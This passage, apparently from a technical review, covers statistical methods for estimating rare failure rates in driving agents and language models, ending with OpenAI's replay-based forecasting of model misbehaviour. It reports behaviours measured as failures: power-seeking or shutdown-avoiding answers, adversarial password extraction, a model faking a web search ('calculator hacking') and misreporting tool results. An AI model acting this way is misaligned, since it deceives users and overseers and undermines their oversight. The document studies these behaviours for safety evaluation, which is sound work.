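| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

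The figures in the first two rows, including the gain, are medians across five agents. In the last two rows, the goal was a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. Finding a failure takes only one bad starting position, but to estimate the rate, the program must sample all the kinds of failure that matter.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Natural sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version they chose with the predictor was more than three times as reliable.

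To check the estimated failure rates, Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million natural attempts for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Few testers of a real robot could run that many. They warn that a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate if the network wrongly rates some positions as safe. They suggest running natural sampling alongside the network, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But if the finished agent fails in a way that the weaker versions never did, natural sampling will find that failure only if it is fairly common.

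### Adaptive sampling of a driving system

The other group tested complete driving systems, one of which steered using camera images. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test. A neural network trained on recordings of real highway traffic drove those vehicles. The simulation had about 500 variables, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 parameters of the network.

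They chose q with the cross-entropy method, which improves it in rounds:

1. The program runs a batch of simulations, starting with the natural distribution.
2. It selects the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
3. It shifts the sampling distribution towards the conditions in those runs, and begins the next round.

The measure of danger was the shortest time to a collision during the run, so the program could learn from near misses before it had encountered a crash. After training, the program tended to box in the tested car and made the vehicles behind that car 20% faster.

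The trained sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as natural sampling. But for the system that did not use cameras, training the sampler took 500,000 simulations, five times as many as the 100,000 used for the final estimate. That much training is worthwhile only if the tester needs a very long test or can reuse the sampler.

The trained sampler also appears to have underestimated the rate of dangerous events at one threshold for danger. It gave 1.08 events per 1,000 runs, while 1.3 million natural runs gave 1.33. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance alone, although it is the largest of four such comparisons.

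### Weight collapse

Importance sampling becomes harder as the number of variables grows. If the variables are independent, the weight of a scenario is the product of one ratio for each variable, and even if every ratio is close to 1, the products can differ enormously. Suppose there are k variables, each with a normal distribution, and the tester shifts the average of each by δ standard deviations. Unless the failures happen to occur where the weights are similar, n weighted runs are worth only about this many ordinary ones:

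n · e^(−kδ²)

Shifting one variable by 0.1 standard deviations reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 runs to about 9,900. Shifting each of 500 variables by the same amount reduces it to 67. The average weight is still 1, but the typical run has a weight of about 0.08, and a few runs with very large weights raise the average. If the tester doubles the shift to 0.2 standard deviations for all 500 variables, the formula gives an effective sample size below one.

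O'Kelly and colleagues kept the weights stable by restricting how far the sampler could move. For example, it could change the average of each of the 404 network parameters by at most 0.01. This restriction probably also limited how much more dangerous the traffic could become, which may help explain why the gain was only a factor of 2 to 20. They left methods that work better with many variables to future work.

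### Undercounting without warning

A tester can notice weight collapse if a few runs supply most of the estimate, but will find it much harder to notice that the failures with the largest weights are missing from the sample. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that when such failures are missing, the estimate can settle far below the true rate while its measured error looks small.

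Their proof uses one normally distributed variable and two regions of failure. Suppose the variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the car fails when the variable is above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the upper region samples from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half the runs then end in failure, and the estimate settles at 32 failures per million runs. The true rate is about 1,380 per million, because values below −3 are much more common in real use than values above 4. The tester's distribution produces a value below −3 only about once in 800 billion runs, so a longer test would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

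Automatic search can also miss important regions. In one experiment by Arief and colleagues, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of two important regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. The method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions.

Arief and colleagues avoid undercounting by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. They assume that any scenario more extreme than a failure is also a failure, which means that any scenario milder than a safe one is also safe. The method then has four steps:

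1. Run a first batch of scenarios and record which ones the agent handles safely.
2. Mark as safe every scenario that is milder in all its variables than one of these.
3. Train a neural network to outline the failures, and enlarge the outline until it contains everything not marked as safe.
4. Find the most likely scenario in each part of the enlarged region, sample around all of them, and use the weights to estimate the region's natural probability.

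Because the region contains every possible failure, its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. A poor neural network makes this bound looser, but it remains valid. In one experiment, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true failure rate.

They also simulated a car following a human-driven vehicle whose driver changed the pressure on the pedals at random every four seconds for a minute. About 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimate that natural sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

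The guarantee depends on failures becoming no less likely as scenarios become more extreme. Arief and colleagues controlled their car with a simple formula, and their plots for some of the variables were consistent with this assumption. The assumption is close to the "rational" behaviour that Li, Sifakis and colleagues looked for in eight open autopilots and mostly did not find, so the upper bound could be wrong for systems like these.

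Another approach replaces the single distribution q with a series of distributions that move gradually from ordinary conditions towards failures. A probability of one in a million can then be estimated as the product of six probabilities of one in ten. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared its version of this approach with an older one, adaptive multilevel splitting, and with natural sampling, allowing each method the same number of simulations.

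One test used a simulated car that had to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that its controller worked when the car started from rest, but with tiny random starting speeds it failed in about 16 runs per million. Multilevel splitting had more than twice the mean squared error of natural sampling because it explored the narrow, irregular region of failures badly. Sinha and colleagues' method had less than half the error of natural sampling. On a racing game, their method distinguished two agents with almost equal average scores, 903 and 899, whose rates of very low scores were about 25 and 9.5 per million.

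### Changing traffic only at selected moments

A simulated drive has a huge number of variables, because every surrounding vehicle chooses a manoeuvre several times a second. Changing the probabilities of all these choices would leave a few drives with almost all the weight in the estimate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes keeping the simulated traffic natural almost all the time, while making dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for selected vehicles at selected moments.

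Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, developed the idea further. The weight of a drive is a product over its time steps:

w = product of p(manoeuvre | situation) / q(manoeuvre | situation)

At every step where the program doesn't alter the traffic, p and q are equal and the ratio is 1, so that step doesn't affect the weight.

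Suppose a driver has a natural chance of 1 in 1,000 of cutting in sharply at a certain moment, and the program raises it to 1 in 10. The ratio is about 0.01 if the driver cuts in and 1.11 otherwise. If the program did this once per drive, these would be the only two weights. If it did this at 50 moments in every drive, a typical drive would include five sharp cut-ins and have a weight of about one hundred-millionth. About one drive in 200 would include none and have a weight of about 185. A single crash on one of those drives would dominate the estimate.

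The program therefore has to choose the right moments to act, and Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. In the training data they kept only critical moments, when a cautious calculation showed that a crash was possible within, for example, the next second. Liu and Feng's variance theorem explains why this speeds up learning. Michigan Engineering (2023), the news service of the university's engineering college, also credits this selection with making tests shorter and much cheaper.

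In a preliminary experiment, the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. The filter removed 80.5% of complete drives and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained by the same method on all the data made no progress.

Estimating a crash rate requires a different goal, because causing more crashes doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. Feng and colleagues penalised the network for each crash according to the crash's weight. This encouraged the network to make crashes with large weights more common, which reduced those weights.

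When the network learned from traffic it was controlling itself, crashes became much more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by controlling the traffic with a fixed rule while they collected the training data.

### Measured savings

Feng and colleagues measured how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

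| Setting | Drives in natural traffic | Drives in the trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

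On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but the test needed only 2,100 times fewer drives. If every crash had carried equal weight, 30 crashes would have been enough, and the test would have taken about 9,400 drives. It took about ten times as many because the weights were uneven.

The researchers checked this result against 234 million drives in natural simulated traffic. The two methods agreed, within their precision, on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact. At the measured rate, the natural drives would have included only about 37 crashes. The check could therefore have revealed a large error, but not whether the faster method had missed a crash type that made up 5% of the total, since only about two such crashes would have occurred. The researchers also tested a second driving model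 in the same traffic without retraining the network, and the test was still about 1,000 times faster.

The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, with the virtual traffic described earlier, on Mcity's urban track and the 4-km highway track in Ypsilanti. These tests produced the largest savings in the table, but those savings are also the hardest to verify. The figure of 25 million laps in natural traffic must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate, since nobody drove that many. If the trained traffic missed a common type of crash, the estimated rate would be too low and the calculated saving too large.

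The method helps testers find failures faster only if the program makes those failures more common. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes to the road. They suggest that testers could add such conditions by collecting more data on how often each occurs. Even then, failures that begin at moments the program doesn't classify as critical would occur at their natural rate, so finding them would take as long as before.

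### The University of Michigan's assessment framework

The safety assessment framework that the University of Michigan released in 2025 uses this method in its Driving Intelligence Test, the traffic test in which Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles.

Importance sampling is hardly necessary for testing a car that crashes this often. Observing 96 crashes would take about 32,000 miles in natural traffic, which a simulator could provide. For a car as safe as the average driver in Michigan, whose crash rate is about 1,000 times lower, the same number of crashes would take about 32 million miles. The method is therefore more valuable for safer cars, but its estimates for them are also harder to check against natural driving.

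### Updating the surrogate during the test

Many of these methods use a surrogate model to predict where the agent will fail, and the predictions may be wrong for the agent under test. Yang and colleagues try to correct the surrogate as results arrive. In their 2025 method, IRTest (short for "intelligent resilience testing"), the surrogate is a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the state at the start of a test. They first train it on the results of a different agent doing the same job. The test then repeats these steps:

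1. The program draws a starting state from the natural distribution. With probability ε, it uses this state whatever the surrogate predicts.
2. Otherwise, it keeps drawing states until the surrogate flags one as risky, for example by predicting a failure probability above 0.5.
3. It runs the real agent from the chosen state and records whether the agent fails.
4. After every 5,000 tests, it retrains the surrogate on all the results so far.

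If the surrogate flags 1% of natural states and ε is 0.2, the program samples flagged states about 80 times as often as they naturally occur and the others one fifth as often. The weights are therefore about 0.0125 for flagged states and 5 for the others, so one unflagged failure would count as much as about 400 flagged ones in an estimate of the failure rate. But Yang and colleagues focus on finding failures and use the weights only in a version of the method for small test budgets.

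They tried IRTest on three simulated tasks. In the first, three agents had to catch a prey, and in the second, three agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. In the third, a two-legged robot had to walk over pits, stumps and grass. They judged the surrogate on 200,000 other runs of the tested agent, using three measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged states in which the agent fails.
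- Recall is the share of failures that the surrogate flags.
- Average precision combines the two over all possible thresholds, and a perfect surrogate would score 1.

The table shows each measure before the test and after 150,000 runs, with ε at 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Task | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey | 0.081 → 0.156 | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
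| Reaching landmarks | 0.119 → 0.592 | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| Walking | 0.182 → 0.267 | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

Average precision rose by 93%, 397% and 47% in the three tasks. The share of risky-looking tests that ended in failure also rose in every task, so the method found failures more efficiently. But recall fell in two of them. In the landmark task, recall reached 64% after 25,000 tests, then dropped to 51% while precision continued to rise. By the end of the prey task, the surrogate was missing about three quarters of the failures.

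The fall probably happened because the surrogate was retrained mainly on states it had flagged itself. Many of those states were safe, so it learned to flag fewer, and its training data included relatively few examples of the failures it was missing. Natural tests counteract this. Final recall was only 10% in the prey task and 4% in the walking task without natural tests, compared with 42% and 45% when half the tests were natural, but precision was lower with them. Lowering the threshold also raises recall. In the prey task with ε at 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 gave a final recall of 94%, but the agent failed in only 3.5% of the flagged states.

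For testers who can run only a limited number of tests, Yang and colleagues combine three surrogates trained on different agents and mainly adjust the weight given to each. This requires less data than retraining a whole network. After 10,000 tests, average precision was 40%, 154% and 7% higher in the three tasks than with ordinary retraining. But one of the three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can identify a good surrogate when one is available, but not how well it works when all the surrogates were trained on other agents.

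### Coverage guaranteed only in the limit

Yang and colleagues say that IRTest guarantees 100% coverage of the states in which the agent fails, because it always draws a share ε of its tests from the natural distribution. The guarantee holds only as the number of tests grows without limit. IRTest samples unflagged states at ε times their natural rate, so it takes longer than natural sampling to find a failure in one of them.

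Suppose the surrogate misses a failure that occurs naturally once in a million tests:

| Share of tests drawn naturally (ε) | Chance of seeing the failure in 150,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 3 million |
| 20% | 3% | 15 million |
| 5% | 0.7% | 60 million |

Retraining can improve these odds if the missed failure resembles others already in the surrogate's training data. If it doesn't, retraining can't help until the failure occurs in one of the natural tests. With ε at 0.2, that takes 5 million tests on average.

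## Estimating a failure rate when no failure has been observed

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and under the rule of three that limit is often too high to be useful. To learn more without further testing, an assessor needs evidence other than the failure count, such as what engineers knew about the agent before the test, how close the agent came to failing, or, for a language model, how likely each query was to produce a failure.

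### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which is the probability the assessor gives each failure rate before the test. After the test, the assessor shifts probability towards the rates that make the observed result more likely.

Suppose an assessor thinks a car is either 100 times safer than human drivers or exactly as deadly, and puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it is safer. Over 69 million miles, the car would have a 99% chance of causing no deaths if it is safer, and a 47% chance if it is as deadly as human drivers. No deaths over that distance is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car is safer. If the car does cause no deaths, multiplying the odds by 2.1 gives 19 to 1, or 95% confidence that it is safer.

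An assessor might base the prior on simulations, the record of similar systems, or a backup system simple enough for engineers to verify. But such evidence is rarely enough to determine how probable each possible failure rate is, so many analysts choose a probability distribution that is mathematically convenient. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, for which the assessor had no evidence.

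Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the agent.

In their main example, the assessor has confidence a that the death rate is no higher than a target T, and wants to show that it is below a higher limit L. After n miles without a death, the worst prior places all of a exactly at T and the rest just above L. The safe car is then as dangerous as the stated belief allows, and the unsafe car is as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. The resulting confidence that the rate is below L is:

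C = a(1 − T)^n / [a(1 − T)^n + (1 − a)(1 − L)^n]

Zhao and colleagues set L at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and T at a hundredth of that. They calculated the distance needed for 95% confidence when a is 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two rows:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
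| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles.

The table also shows why critics can object that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence doesn't need to test the car at all. One who starts with 90% gains only five percentage points from 69 million miles. A car as deadly as human drivers would cover that distance without a death almost half the time. The original 90% is already a strong belief about a car that is supposed to be 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues say that ways of justifying such strong priors still need investigation.

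By the same reasoning, one death would raise the distance this method requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. An ordinary test that allows one death would require 435 million. The increase is so large because the assessor in the example rules out only death rates below one in 10^15 miles, a floor that allows for events such as a burst tyre. After a death, the worst prior puts the assessor's 90% probability at that floor. A death is almost impossible at such a low rate, so observing one counts heavily against the belief that the car is safe. Raising the floor to one in 10^12 miles would cut the distance to about 920 million.

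Pessimistic inputs don't guarantee a cautious estimate. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question, such as confidence in a limit, can give an optimistic answer to another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad found a related problem with coarse records. If a log records that a car's safety monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even an analysis meant to be cautious can give a dangerously optimistic result.

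### Fitting the tail of near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they could provide evidence about the safety of a car that has never crashed. One crude measure is how often a human safety driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues argue against treating a fall in this rate as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes overlook a danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. An update could also make the car more dangerous even if takeovers had been falling before it.

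A more direct measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It is zero at contact. Extreme value theory, which meteorologists and hydrologists also use, provides a way to extend a record of short times to zero. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values of very different quantities follow curves from the same small family. Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, describe two ways to fit such a curve. The "peak over threshold" method works as follows:

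1. Choose a threshold, for example 1.5 seconds, and keep every encounter in which the shortest time to collision was below it.
2. For each of these, calculate y, the number of seconds below the threshold.
3. Fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the values of y.
4. Read off the probability that y reaches 1.5 seconds, which means contact, and multiply it by the share of all encounters that fell below the threshold.

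The curve gives the chance that an encounter already below the threshold is more than y seconds below it:

P(more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, reflects how far below the threshold these encounters typically go. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The other method, block maxima, divides the record into blocks, such as hours, and fits a related curve to the closest call in each.

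Small differences in ξ have an enormous effect on the result. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters fall below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.2 seconds:

| Shape (ξ) | Predicted collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 37 |

With only 100 near misses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish between these rows. The curve in the first row ends 0.17 seconds before contact, so it gives a collision zero probability. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) criticises the method for relying on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the tail.

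The tester also has to choose what to measure. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) found that the choice of measure strongly affected the conclusions drawn from the same kind of driving data.

### Comparisons with real crashes

Some predictions from near misses have agreed reasonably well with crash records. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used a 250,000 km field test to estimate how often rear-end collisions occur. They judged the result reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. American vehicles average about half a police-reported crash of any kind over that distance, so counting crashes would have revealed very little. But the comparison covers only rear-end collisions, and it doesn't track how often the same cars later crashed.

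Farah and Azevedo cite an earlier study in which Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the method to right-angle crashes at urban intersections. The measure in that study was the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving at it. At seven of twelve intersections, the predictions were within the range that the Poisson model gave for past crashes.

Farah and Azevedo used data from a driving simulator in which 100 people overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road. Of 1,287 completed manoeuvres, nine ended in a head-on collision, and the researchers removed these before fitting the curves. They tested the fitted curves on data from another simulator experiment and called the approach promising. Block maxima gave the more stable results. But because about one manoeuvre in 143 ended in a collision, the curves had to extend only a short way beyond the data. To predict a rate of one collision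 in a million, they would have to extend much further.

Results from freeways were less encouraging. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* applied both methods to 4,189 lane changes. According to *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, its predicted crash numbers had relatively high error, and this time the threshold method did better than block maxima.

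Researchers have also begun to use sensor data from driverless cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which used data from Waymo's cars, had no crashes to compare with its predictions, so it compared the predicted and observed numbers of near misses. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. An error that changes with severity casts doubt on the crash estimates, because the method extrapolates beyond the most severe near misses to predict crashes.

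### Near misses with different causes

Extending the curve to zero assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, which may be false. A driver who notices a stopped car late and brakes hard produces a near miss, while one who is looking at a phone may crash without braking. Near misses like the first driver's are therefore poor evidence of how often crashes like the second driver's happen.

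Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, tested the assumption on the 100-car study, which recorded people's everyday driving. Using two methods based on extreme value theory, they found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the car struck a vehicle ahead and near-crashes of the same type. They attribute this to how researchers select near-crashes, which can easily bias the sample.

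A more recent analysis, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, is more favourable, concluding that near-crashes are useful for studying moderate- and high-severity events but that their validity for extreme crashes still needs improvement. Near-crashes therefore seem most trustworthy for the types of crash that are easiest to count directly.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

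A language model can reply differently to the same query, so a query that produced a harmless reply in a test might produce a harmful one on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. They call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, written here as E. Like time to collision, E measures how close the agent came to failing.

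The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the expected use and estimate E for each one.
2. Convert each E to a score, −ln(−ln E), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score belongs roughly to a one-in-1,000 query.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

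The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which predicts it for many distributions if the scores are far enough into the tail. In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the others:

| How rare the query is | Score | Chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.77 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 |
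| 1 in 10,000 | −1.39 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.69 | 13.5% |

Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures. Yet the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the behaviour about one time in seven.

The same line can predict how many queries exceed a chosen level of risk, or the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities E₁ to Eₙ, that chance is:

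1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) … (1 − Eₙ)

This can be high even when every individual E is low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

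The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders (a factor of about 250) for the simpler method. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by much more. Most of these large relative errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

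Other forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more accurate. Their predictions of the share of queries that would exceed a given risk were off by an average factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities, but a harmful reply can take many other forms. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 complete replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

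They also tried the method on questions with two possible answers, one of which showed behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability of that answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But when no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

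All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their requests or attackers adapt to the model. They also made forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, whereas a popular service may receive millions of times as many.

### Forecasts that were too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found that the method can fail on real users' prompts even when the distribution stays the same. They took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate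 a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

They divide the error into three parts:

- Chance differences between samples cause errors for every model. With ten points, these make the forecast too high on average, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues.
- The tail may curve instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.
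- The sample may lack a rare kind of query that carries much more risk than the others, which makes the forecast too low.

Collecting more points from common queries can reduce the first error but not the last. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They also blocked changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier.

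In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users. A rare kind of adversarial prompt was usually absent from the sample of 44 but present among the 891 deployment prompts. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. The training tasks included the rare kind of prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that training helps with a kind the developer has never encountered.

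### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare output more directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often inputs from a known distribution make a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Importance sampling had smaller average errors than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

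*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines the same problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero. The best earlier method based on the model's internal activity avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a version of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal activity, and it was less biased in two of the three small models. They add that the method that overestimates might still be preferable for a cautious safety audit.

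For larger models, a tester may have access only to the replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also used a form of splitting to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. The method needed as few as 200 test replies. But the prompts were random points that a program converted into text, not messages from users. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often such long replies occur in use.

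Two other papers study repeated attempts at the same query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful reply by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting the samples to correct for the difference. This could make it possible to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 10,000 samples to predict how often at least one of a much larger number of attempts will succeed, including attempts to break a model's safeguards.

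### A failure that leaves no trace

None of these methods can anticipate a new kind of failure unrelated to anything in the data, but conservative Bayesian inference offers some protection because a clean record is evidence against every kind of failure, including ones nobody has imagined. It can still produce too much confidence if the prior is too optimistic. Suppose engineers were 90% confident in a car's safety only because they had overlooked a possible fault, and should have been 50% confident. After 69 million miles without a death, the formula would give them 95% confidence instead of the correct 68%.

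A failure rate estimated from near misses can be far too low if some failures happen without near misses. Suppose a car usually brakes for pedestrians, and extrapolating from its near misses gives a rate of one collision per 10 million crossings. But its sensors fail to detect one pedestrian in a million, and the car hits that person without braking. The true rate is then 1.1 collisions per million crossings, 11 times the estimate. A record of 100,000 crossings has a 90% chance of containing no undetected pedestrian. Recording more near misses with detected pedestrians would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting it.

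A forecast from queries can fail in the same way. If one query in 100,000 has an unusual form that produces a harmful reply half the time, a sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none. The fitted line then describes only the other queries. If those are nearly harmless, the forecast will be close to zero, even though a million queries would produce about five harmful replies.

The rule of three still holds in both examples because it makes no assumption about the causes of failure. With no collisions in 100,000 crossings, the upper limit is 30 per million, and with no harmful replies to 1,000 queries, it is 3,000 per million. These limits are far above the true rates of 1.1 and 5 per million, whereas the forecasts are too low.

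## Replaying recorded use to test language-model agents

The developer of a popular language model already has a record of what people ask it. OpenAI replays such records to test new models before release, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Real users supply the natural distribution of requests, so testers, unlike the makers of traffic simulators, don't have to model people's behaviour. OpenAI can also check each forecast of a new model's behaviour once the model is in use.

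### The steps of a replay

Williams and colleagues carry out a replay in five steps:

1. They sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
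4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the grader, which is another language model. For each kind, the share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a company's revenue in each of two years and then asked for the growth as a percentage. The replay keeps both questions and GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and GPT-5.4 answers the second question. If GPT-5.4 does the calculation by typing it into its web browser, while behaving as if it had searched for information, the grader flags the reply as "calculator hacking".

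Fixing the grader's instructions in advance stops the developer from redefining failure once the results are known. But the same grader labels both the replayed and the real replies, so a close match between the forecast and the measured failure rate shows only that the forecast predicted the grader's labels. If the grader missed half of all failures both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly and still be half the true rate. The tester would still need the corrections for grader error described earlier.

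### Forecasts for four models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or the treatment of vulnerable users, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. They calculated the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

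OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate. The rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so forecasts that were all wrong by a factor of two or three could still correlate strongly with them.

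The GPT-5.4 forecasts varied widely in quality. These six examples are in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting what tools returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
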